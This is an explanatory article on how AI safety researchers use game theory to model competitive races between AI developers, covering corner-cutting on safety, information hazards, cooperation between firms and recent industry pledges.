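# How AI Safety Researchers Model Racing, Corner-Cutting and Conflict

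## The basic model: teams that trade safety for speed

In an AI race, several companies or states each try to be the first to build a powerful AI system. Precautions take time, so a developer that tests less may finish sooner. Since 2013, researchers in AI safety (the field that studies how to keep such systems from doing serious harm) have asked whether racing makes developers less careful. They use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

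People use the phrase "arms race" for two different dangers, war and carelessness. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) distinguishes between them. A state may attack a rival to stop it from gaining a powerful technology, in which case the fighting causes the harm. But a technology can also cause harm by accident while a state is still developing it. One of the paper's examples is an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, which came from the country's own biological weapons programme. In another, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear fusion reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the US government to delay the atomic bomb to allow more calculations. The government went ahead, partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. The safety researchers' models are mostly about accidental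 harm. Whether racing also makes rivals more likely to fight is a separate question, with an older literature in international relations.

Two works laid the foundations. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an eight-page technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. The journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016, and later papers usually cite that version. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, discusses companies in a market, using prose rather than equations. It argues that competition could push firms to spend less on safety than they themselves would like. The idea has since become standard. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) lists competitive underinvestment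 in safety among the "familiar mechanisms" and cites the 2016 version of *Racing to the Precipice* for it.

### Helmets and the race to the bottom

Professional ice hockey players of the 1960s skated without helmets, though they knew the danger. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), by the economist Thomas Schelling, opens with a *Newsweek* report on a player who had suffered a brain injury from a stick. Another player told the magazine that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't "because the other guys don't." He added that nobody would mind if the league forced everyone to wear one.

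EconPort's teaching module *Why do hockey players support helmet rules* models this as a game between two teams. A player without a helmet sees and hears a little better and looks tougher. So each team would most like to be the only one without helmets, and least like to be the only one with them. Both teams would rather that everyone wore a helmet than that no one did, since the odds of winning are the same and fewer players get hurt. But each team does better without helmets whatever the other team does, so neither wears them.

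Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium isn't necessarily good for the players. Both hockey teams would be better off in helmets, but a team that wore them alone would only lose more games. It took a rule to change this, and from the 1979–80 season the National Hockey League required every new player to wear a helmet.

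A race to the bottom leads to a bad equilibrium: rivals cut safety in response to one another until all are worse off than if none had. Competition produces such a race only when the reward depends on relative performance, according to a 2005 Taipei Times column on Schelling. For example, a hockey player who sees slightly better gains no advantage once all the others see slightly better too. Being first to build an AI is also a matter of relative performance.

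### The set-up

Developers can take more or less care, so Armstrong and colleagues let each of n teams choose a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Each team also has a capability c, its skill at building AI, which it cannot choose. Each team's c is an independent random draw from the range 0 to μ, with all values equally likely. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first and wins.

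The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s or causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Suppose one team has capability 0.9 and safety level 0.7, and its rival has capability 0.6 and safety level 0.3. Their scores are 0.2 and 0.3. The less capable team wins because it is less careful, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 0.7. The losing team's higher safety level does not reduce this risk, because its AI is never used.

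Each team wants the highest expected payoff, on this scale:

- 1 if its own AI succeeds
- 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds
- 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster, whoever the winner is

Enmity, written e, is how much a team minds a rival's success. At e = 0, a team does not care who builds the AI so long as it works, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues note that enmity could be even higher, so that teams would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, but they leave that case out.

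The range of capability, μ, determines how much capability counts in the race. Dropping every precaution raises a team's score by at most 1. If μ is 10, that gain is only a tenth of the range, so recklessness will seldom make up for a lack of capability. If μ is 0.1, capability hardly matters and the least careful team nearly always wins.

Every team in this model knows the odds, and no outcome is worse for it than a disaster, so any risk in the model comes from the competition itself. Later modellers have kept much of this design. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries and again measures safety from 0 to 1. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, where W is the size of the winner's advantage.

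### The solution when nobody knows any team's capability

The level of safety teams choose depends on what they know about one another, and Armstrong and colleagues solve the game for several states of knowledge. In the simplest, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that AI researchers at the time knew what resources they had, but not how hard AI was or which approach would lead to it. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the case as a lower bound on what real competitors know, which seems the safer reading.

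Because the teams are identical, all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. We can find s by supposing that one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε while the others stay at s.

The cut adds ε to the team's score and raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, regardless of the number of rivals. It shifts the team's whole range of possible scores up by ε. With probability ε/μ, the team now scores higher than any rival can, so it is sure to win. These new scores replace an equally wide strip at the bottom of the range, where the team almost never won.

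A win is worth s to the team, because its AI succeeds with probability s, while a rival's win is worth s(1 − e) to it. The difference is s·e, so the extra chance of winning from the cut is worth ε·s·e/μ.

But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the probability of its AI causing a disaster is now higher by ε, so the added risk is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, for otherwise the team would want to cut further or to restore some safety. Setting s·e/μ equal to 1/n gives

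s = μ/(en) when μ is below en, and s = 1 otherwise.

The risk of disaster is 1 − s. Suppose two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 both start at full safety. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its expected payoff rises by 0.01 from the better chance of winning and falls by 0.005 from the added risk of disaster, so it makes the cut. When both teams are at s = 1/2, the same cut gains only 0.005, which equals the loss, so they stop cutting. The gain shrinks because winning is worth less as safety falls, since a careless winner will probably cause a disaster.

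The table gives three cases, all with e = 1. The last two columns follow from the payoffs above.

| Teams (n) | Weight of capability (μ) | Safety level (s) | Risk of disaster | Each team's expected payoff | The same if all chose s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 1/25 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the first row, each team wins half the time, just as it would if both were perfectly careful. Like the hockey players who risked head injuries, the teams gain no advantage over each other by cutting corners on safety, and each team's payoff is halved.

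Going from two teams to five raises the risk from 1/2 to 4/5 because each team has less reason to maintain safety. A team's safety level matters only if it wins, and with five teams it has one chance in five of winning. Cutting safety therefore has a smaller expected downside, while the gain from a cut stays the same.

Doubling μ instead reduces the gain from cutting precautions. Skill then spreads the teams twice as far apart, so a small cut is half as likely to move a team past its rivals. With two teams, that is enough to make cutting pointless, and the risk falls to zero. Lower enmity also reduces the gain, because a team that minds losing less will risk less to avoid it. As μ approaches 0 and skill stops mattering, the teams end up taking no precautions.

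Armstrong and colleagues calculate the equilibrium directly, but they suggest that real teams might reach it through a series of small cuts, each made in response to the others. Their payoffs can be used to trace this process for two teams that start at full safety, again with μ = 1 and e = 1. The teams take turns, each choosing the safety level that gives it the highest expected payoff against the other's current level. The first team to move cuts to about 0.82. This raises its chance of winning from 1/2 to 2/3 and its expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.54, but the gain lasts only until the rival responds. The rival's payoff has dropped to 0.33, and its best response is about 0.70. The next moves are to 0.62, 0.57 and 0.54, and the steps keep shrinking as the teams approach 1/2.

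### What the model assumes

A model this small has to leave out a great deal. Its main assumptions are these:

- One team wins, the team with the highest score always wins, and only the winner's safety matters.
- All teams choose their safety level once, at the same moment.
- Every team feels the same enmity towards every other.
- A disaster is equally bad for all teams, and a team that chooses s = 1 runs no risk of one.
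- No regulator, court or customer punishes a team for cutting safety.
- No team can attack or sabotage another.

Armstrong and colleagues note some of these themselves. In a footnote, they say the model could vary the enmity between different pairs of teams, make information about capabilities imprecise, add uncertainty about safety levels and outcomes, or replace the jump to equilibrium with a process over time. They thought the simple version "enough to gain useful insights". In the abstract of the journal version, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), they are slightly more careful and say the results suggest ways to make development safer "should these results persist in more realistic models". They do not mention regulators, attacks, or disasters that hurt some teams more than others in the footnote.

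The assumption that the highest score always wins has drawn the most direct criticism. Emery-Xu and colleagues call it a strong assumption, since research involves luck and a weaker team sometimes gets there first. Bostrom's own account of the model softens it somewhat. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group post on his book *Superintelligence*, he describes capability as "raw ability and luck". But in the 2016 model, luck affects only the initial draw of capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues let a higher score raise the odds of winning without guaranteeing a win. For two states that do not know their capabilities, the safety level becomes μ/(2e) divided by a number between 0 and 1, again with a ceiling of 1. When the higher score always wins, that number is 1 and the formula is the one above. More luck makes the number smaller and the race safer, because cutting corners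 no longer gives a reliable lead. So in this case the assumption makes the race look more dangerous, though the basic mechanism still works without it.

It probably also matters that teams in the model choose their safety level only once. A real developer can slow down if it begins to fear its half-finished system, so this assumption probably overstates the risk. The model understates the risk by letting teams choose total safety (s = 1), which no real developer can achieve. The table shows that competition adds no risk when μ is 2 only because teams have that option.

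Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues credit regulators, courts and customers for this. All three make a company pay for more of the harm it causes, whereas a team in the 2016 model bears only its own share of a disaster.

The model is of limited use for studying conflict because the teams cannot attack one another. Armstrong and colleagues call their subject an "AI arms race", but the teams can harm one another only by accident. A team that fears it is falling behind can respond only by cutting its own safety.

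## What information, hostility and the number of teams do to the risk

Whether a team fears that it is falling behind depends on what it knows. In the case solved above, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability (private information) and for teams that know every team's (public information). They were surprised to find that the race is more dangerous when teams know more.

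### Teams that know only their own capability

A strong team will probably win anyway, so it can afford precautions. A weak team's safety level matters only in the unlikely event that it wins, so it has little to lose by cutting. The solution is therefore a rule that ties safety to capability. Writing x for a team's own capability, the rule is

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), with a ceiling of 1.

With two teams and e = 1, each team's safety level is half its capability. To check this, suppose a team with capability x cuts its safety by ε. The cut hurts the team only if it would have won anyway, which happens when its rival is less capable. That has probability x/μ, so the expected loss is ε·x/μ.

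The team gains by overtaking a slightly stronger rival. Teams spend half their capability on safety, so their scores are half as far apart as their capabilities, and the cut takes the team past rivals up to 2ε stronger. This adds 2ε/μ to its chance of winning. Each extra win is still worth s·e, which here is x/2, so the gain is ε·x/μ, the same as the loss.

Under this rule the strongest team always wins. When μ is 1, the stronger of two teams has an average capability of 2/3 and an average safety level of 1/3, so the risk of disaster is 2/3. The risk is 1/2 when no team knows its capability. A team that doesn't know its capability has an even chance of winning, so cutting safety puts it in serious danger from its own work. Once teams know their own capability, weak teams cut safety heavily, and stronger teams have to cut it too to stay ahead of them.

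### Teams that know everything

When all capabilities are public, the risk depends on Δ, the gap between the two strongest teams. The leader's safety level is Δ/e, again capped at 1.

The second team could still win by cutting its safety level far enough. If the leader's level is s, the second team has to go just below s − Δ, and its AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The second team does better by overtaking only when s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e. So the leader chooses the highest safety level that doesn't make overtaking worthwhile.

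If the two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3. If the second team's capability is 0.85 instead, the leader's safety level drops to 0.05 and a disaster is almost certain. Under private information, the leader would choose 0.45 in both cases because it would not know how close its rival was.

For two teams, the risk of disaster comes out as follows:

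| Enmity (e) | Weight of capability (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 5/9 | 5/12 |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, Bostrom's term for harm that comes from knowledge.

As enmity falls, public information goes from being riskier than private information to being safer. With μ fixed at 1.5, the risk when e is 1 is 50% under private information and 52% under public. When e is 0.5, it is 33% under private information and 30% under public. Halving enmity doubles the leader's safety level under public information, up to the ceiling, but raises it by only a third under private information, from x/2 to x/1.5.

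When μ is high, the risk of disaster is lower under private information than under public information. With private information, a disaster requires a weak winner, which means every team must be weak. Under public information, a disaster can happen even among strong teams if the top two are close. With two teams, doubling an already large μ cuts the risk to a quarter under private information but only to about half under public information.

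Armstrong and colleagues cautiously conclude from this that teams might share what they know when enmity and μ are low, and keep it to themselves otherwise. But they note that secrecy also hinders trust and makes agreements harder to reach.

### What lower enmity can and cannot do

Lower enmity reduces the risk in all three cases, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering it by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity has two sources. One is existing rivalry between states. The United States would presumably have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. The other is a technology so powerful that losing the race is dangerous. Coming second with a new fighter jet does little harm, so even bitter rivals have little reason to cut corners on one. Building trust seems likely to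 help mainly with the first source.

Under private information, a risk remains even when the teams hardly mind who wins. As e approaches 0, the rule for choosing precautions approaches s(x) = x, so any team with a capability below 1 still takes less than full precautions. With two teams and μ = 0.5, the winner's capability averages 1/3, so the risk stays near 2/3.

This looks odd, because every team would be better off if all of them took full care. The corner-cutting starts with the weakest teams. A team with almost no chance of winning has almost nothing to lose by cutting corners, so even slight enmity is enough to make it do so. A somewhat stronger team then has to cut corners too, because taking full care might let a weaker, less careful team win. The same reasoning applies to each stronger team in turn. The result probably depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins.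 Emery-Xu and colleagues, who allow for luck, find that states under private information choose full safety as enmity approaches 0.

### When luck plays a part

Luck also changes the result about information. Emery-Xu and colleagues call a race decisive if a small lead in score greatly raises the chance of winning, and they measure decisiveness with a number m. A state whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)). A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning at m = 1, 77% at m = 6 and 88% at m = 10. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. As m grows without limit, the race approaches the one in the 2016 model.

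In the model, risk generally rises with decisiveness, which is low when nobody knows which approach will work and high when the remaining steps are clear. Work on the atomic bomb went from low to high decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the US government could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and it spent heavily on building one.

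Public information has two opposing effects in such a race. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while rivals who learn that they are close cut corners much more than they would have otherwise. The second effect is larger when decisiveness and enmity are both high, which makes public information more dangerous than private, as in the 2016 model. The first effect is larger when decisiveness is low. In a simulation with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, the more dangerous condition switches between public and private information at m = 6.

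The order switches because luck matters most when rivals are evenly matched. A small cut in safety does most to change who wins between such rivals, but luck removes much of that advantage, so they restore their precautions quickly as m falls. Under private information, much of the risk comes from weak states that do not know how far behind they are, and their behaviour changes more slowly. Even without luck, public information adds little risk at these settings, since the risk is about 49% under the 2016 formulas whether information is public or private. As in the older result, states that do not know even their own capability are always at least as safe as states with private information.

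Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness helps in the early, uncertain stages of a technology and becomes dangerous near the end. They illustrate this with historical cases, which fit loosely. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles fast. By 1961 it had 40, and learned that the Soviet Union had only four. The satellite Sputnik, by contrast, was public proof of what the Soviet Union could do, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. The United States sped up in both cases, but neither case shows how much safety it gave up to do so. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that the Space Race was probably less risky than many other technology races.

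### More developers

In the 2016 model, extra teams raise the risk when capabilities are unknown or public, unless every team is already fully safe. When capabilities are private, extra teams can lower the risk. For example, when e = 0.5 and μ = 4, it falls from about 4.7% with two teams to about 4.0% with five.

Teams are quicker to cut corners when there are five of them than when there are two. A team takes less than full precautions if its capability is below 1.5 in a race of two, or below 3 in a race of five. But the winner is the most capable of the five, so even when its capability is below 3, it is usually only slightly below, and the team takes nearly full precautions. If capabilities are public, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 12% to 27%, because the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability.

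Recent work on companies is more pessimistic. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the resulting AGI is more likely to be catastrophic.

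Firms keep racing when there are more than a critical number of them, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Wioletta Dziuda, who works at the public policy school UChicago Harris, explains why in a 2026 article from the school. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well stay in the race and hope to win. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they make it safer when the number of firms is below that critical number and more dangerous when it is above it.

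One of the three, Mattias Polborn, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion a year earlier. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), he finds that having two competitors is the worst case and that adding more makes everyone less reckless.

Much of the difference from the 2016 model comes from whose carelessness can cause harm. In that model, a team's carelessness does harm only if the team wins, so each new rival gives it less reason to be careful. In Polborn's model, every developer uses its technology, and the least restrained one determines the risk for all. A developer that goes further than the others therefore adds to the danger whether or not it wins. It also gains less by doing so as the number of developers grows, because a slight advantage is less likely to decide a contest among many. By Polborn's formula, however, a third developer reduces recklessness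 only if the gain from winning is smaller than the loss from a catastrophe.

Neither assumption is clearly right for AI. Several companies already have powerful systems in use at once, which is closer to Polborn's assumption, but a single decisive breakthrough would be closer to the 2016 one. Counting the losers' carelessness too does not in itself make a race safer. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let winner and loser contribute equally to safety, with no information and enmity of 1, each state's safety level falls to half of what it would otherwise be (unless the ceiling applied), because each state then controls only half of the safety of its own victory.

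Competition can also make firms too slow. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' experiments at no cost.

### How people behave in a race

These models assume players who calculate perfectly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people play. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

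In each round, players also earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. At the end, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

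These rules make a little recklessness very tempting. In a nine-round race with a 60% maximum, one Unsafe move against a rival who always plays Safe wins the whole prize at a risk of less than 7%. But when the maximum is high, both players do much worse if both are reckless. If both always choose Safe, each can expect about 59 points. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect about 27 points with a 60% maximum and 7 with a 90% maximum. With a 10% maximum, each can expect about 61, so constant Unsafe play did not harm pairs in that group.

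Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions, which were that people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a person's choice in a separate gambling task would predict how they played. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels. A 10% group, added after the researchers saw the first results, chose it 64% of the time. So people played Unsafe more often when the risk was very low, but they still chose it more than half the time when it was ruinous for the pair.

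The paper's main findings come from an exploratory search for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The best predictor of an Unsafe move was the rival's move in the previous round. If the rival had played Unsafe, the odds of an Unsafe move were about 2.3 times as high. This may partly reflect pairs that were reckless throughout. In a second analysis that accounted for such differences between pairs, the link was less than half as strong and narrowly missed statistical significance.

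The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but mainly after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, and the effect was significant in only one version of the main analysis (p = 0.048).

If the pattern is real, it differs from the 2016 model with public information, which is the closest match because participants could see each other's moves and progress. In that model, the danger comes from a leader who cuts safety because the second team is close. A second team that is far behind has no reason to chase. In the experiment, the players who were behind tended to take the risks, more like the weak teams under private information. The rules may explain some of this. A player who was behind could still catch up, whereas capability in the 2016 model is fixed. And since a setback could hit only a player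 who won or tied, a trailing player who moved Unsafe risked a setback only by catching up.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) repeated the race with seven language models and found no common policy. The models' average Unsafe play over the first five rounds ranged from 17% to 83%, compared with 56% for people.

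## Whether competing companies can agree to keep safety standards

In the models so far, competitors only react to one another, but real companies can also talk, set common standards and check whether others keep them. Askell and colleagues ask when a company would keep such a standard out of self-interest.

### Why the usual incentives are weaker for AI

Customers, courts and regulators keep most industries from racing to the bottom, but Askell and colleagues argue that all three put less pressure on AI companies.

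Few customers can judge the safety of a complex AI system, so most cannot tell which ones to avoid. They could wait to see which systems cause accidents, but that is a poor method if an accident may be irreversible. The companies may not know how safe their systems are either, because nobody fully understands how neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, reach their decisions.

Courts can make a company pay for the harm it causes, but only up to what it owns. A company therefore has little financial reason to treat a global disaster as worse than one that would merely bankrupt it. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, have no single culprit to sue. Regulators have to understand a technology that may change faster than their rules, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can often move to another.

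Sudden progress would weaken these pressures further. A company that leapt years ahead of its rivals could profit from its lead before customers or courts had time to respond.

Racing then pushes spending on safety below even the level these weak incentives would support, because time has become more valuable. At worst, the winner's system is barely worth building, even counting the gains from being first.

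Askell and colleagues point out that being first may bring no advantage. Latecomers can build on the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until the rules are clear. Some business scholars argue that latecomers often do better. If so, companies have less reason to race.

AI companies may also compete indefinitely to stay ahead, whereas in the 2016 model the game ends when one team wins. They would still have a reason to hurry while they were close together, but a leader far ahead could take more care. Askell and colleagues say their paper analyzes pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

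### When it pays to cooperate

In their game, a company cooperates if it keeps its investment in safety at an acceptable level and defects if it doesn't. Companies that cooperate in this sense can still compete on everything else. With two companies, each has four possible payoffs:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Company cooperates** | a | b |
| **Company defects** | c | d |

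Trust, written p, is the probability that the company gives to its rival cooperating. The company cooperates if

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

Suppose a = 4, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 1. Cooperating is then worth 4p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so the company cooperates if p is above 1/2. If the threat of lawsuits lowers c to 2, it cooperates if p is above 1/3. But if c is 5, defecting is worth 4p + 1, which is always more than 4p, so the company defects however much it trusts the other.

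The hockey teams were in this last position. Each most wanted to be the only one without helmets, so trust alone would not have led their players to wear them. When c is 3, each company prefers to cooperate if the other does, so an assurance from the rival may be enough to get both to cooperate. But both companies defecting is also an equilibrium, and they can get stuck there if neither trusts the other.

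Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation more likely, each corresponding to one of the letters. The examples below start from a = 4, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 1 and change one payoff at a time.

| Factor | Meaning | Change | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | The rival is more likely to cooperate | p rises | above 1/2, as before |
| Shared upside | Mutual cooperation is worth more | a rises from 4 to 5 | above 1/3 |
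| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs less | b rises from 0 to 0.5 | above 1/3 |
| Low advantage | Defecting alone gains less | c falls from 3 to 2 | above 1/3 |
| Shared downside | Mutual defection is worse | d falls from 1 to 0.5 | above 1/3 |

The game leaves out some features of real life that make cooperation harder and others that make it easier. Real companies can cooperate partially, neglect safety without meaning to, and misjudge whether a rival is keeping its word. But they also deal with one another repeatedly, so they can reward cooperation and retaliate against defection. Askell and colleagues therefore think a one-off game makes the problem look harder than it is.

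They recommend four strategies:

- Correct mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that companies' interests conflict more than they do.
- Work together on shared research problems, including safety, as far as competition law allows.
- Open more of AI development to outside scrutiny, so that companies can show they are keeping their word.
- Reward high safety standards and penalise low ones, for example by giving careful developers early access to new computing power.

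### Whether self-interest can sustain restraint

If shared downside works as the table suggests, a more dangerous technology should make companies more willing to hold back. Two recent models give conflicting results on this.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change how fast they develop capabilities at any moment, from a standstill to full speed. Safety work advances at a fixed rate g, a fraction of full speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Firms that race always go at full speed, while firms that pace keep their capabilities level with safety, and a leader may wait for its rival to catch up.

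What happens depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes while capabilities are ahead of safety:

- When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not.
- When it is in the middle, both are equilibria.
- When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The boundaries of the middle range depend on a firm's profits, which grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate β. If the hazard is constant, the range runs from (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α. Fudenberg and Koh use α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2 in one example, which gives a range from 0.5 to 1.

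When both firms slow from full speed to the speed of safety work, each loses some profit growth but gains from having a slower rival, for a net loss of 0.5. If the hazard is below 0.5, both firms prefer racing together to slowing together, so they have nothing to agree on, although the public might well want them to slow down. A leader that slows while its rival keeps racing loses 1, so it does this willingly only if the hazard is above 1. If the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, a firm slows only if it expects its rival to do the same, much like the companies in the earlier game when c is 3.

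The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about profit. Firms that also cared about harm to others would be more willing to slow down and let safety work catch up. Timing also matters, because a leader whose capabilities are already far ahead of safety work may find waiting too costly and keep racing.

In the middle range, pacing also depends on firms seeing what their rivals are doing. AI companies often have more capable systems than they have released, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before a new capability becomes visible and starts to earn money. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before its rival finds out. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, their formula implies that pacing fails once a cheater can raise its profits about 84% above the pacing level before the rival's response takes effect. If the hazard is high enough, firms can sustain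 pacing however long the delay is.

Fudenberg and Koh's firms can promise to slow down if a rival does, or threaten to speed up if it cheats. Teams in the 2016 model cannot, because they choose their safety level only once. This difference explains why the two results seem to contradict each other, since the 2016 teams take more risks when they know one another's capabilities.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two players race to deploy AGI, and the first to do so pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe and the winner gets a prize V. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, and each player loses D. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

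- πV − (1 − π)D − I for the player that deploys first
- −(1 − π)D for the player that comes second

The catastrophe term is the same in both, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Each player wants to go first whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

For example, let π = 1/2, I = 1, D = 10 and V = 6. A player that deploys first can expect to lose 3, and one that deploys second can expect to lose 5. Each therefore tries to go first, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from 2 to 12. If D is 100, it runs from 2 to 102, so a worse catastrophe widens the region and deters nobody. Askell and colleagues had mentioned a similar possibility in a footnote, where they wrote that a company might release a system it considered worse than nothing, but only if it expected a rival's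 system to be worse still.

The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about what a player achieves by waiting. In Tan's model, if one player waits, the other deploys anyway and is just as likely to cause a catastrophe. In the earlier game's terms, a worse catastrophe lowers b as much as d, so it gives a company no extra reason to cooperate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down reduces the danger at once, and its rival may then slow down too. Without those effects, the firms in their model behave more like Tan's players. A firm that is level with a rival determined to race cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because the rival still advances the frontier.

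Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race is already under way. In a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, cooperation is stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first, and Tan argues that this model instead describes the choice before a race begins. But a race can be under way for years before anyone is ready to deploy, and companies can watch and respond to one another during that time. Tan's model also assumes that safety improves with time, so both players would be safer if both waited. The comparison between going first and coming second leaves out that option, and it fits the last moments of a race better than the years before them.

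If a player thinks it is more careful than its rival, the size of the catastrophe matters again, but a larger catastrophe now makes the race worse. Suppose a player in the example believes that its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 40% chance. It would then deploy first for any prize, however small, because deploying first seems to make a catastrophe less likely. If both players think this way, both rush to deploy. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

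Tan proposes two remedies. The first requires a developer to put up money that it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate, which lowers c in the earlier game. The second guarantees the loser a share of the prize, which raises b. In the example with D = 10, a penalty of 20 or a share of about 45% would stop the players from deploying until the prize was worth the combined risk to both of them. Tan accepts that nobody could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, so the penalty is better suited to smaller disasters.

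### What companies have promised

Some companies have policies that depend on what their rivals do. Askell and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2018 promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. This would help only if OpenAI judged the rival to be careful, and a company that believes it is the careful one may never judge a rival that way.

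OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, its policy on severe risks, allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company with such a clause need not keep a burdensome standard alone, but one careless company could then lead others to lower their standards.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for AI companies to slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Amodei wrote that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom and make those risks worse. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need. Critics warned that government intervention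 might mainly protect the leading companies from competition.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it. President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start", as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). It asks each company for four layers of control:

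- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Self-regulation in other industries suggests that the lack of penalties matters. Askell and colleagues compare the US chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which experts generally consider more successful. One possible reason is that the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose sanctions.

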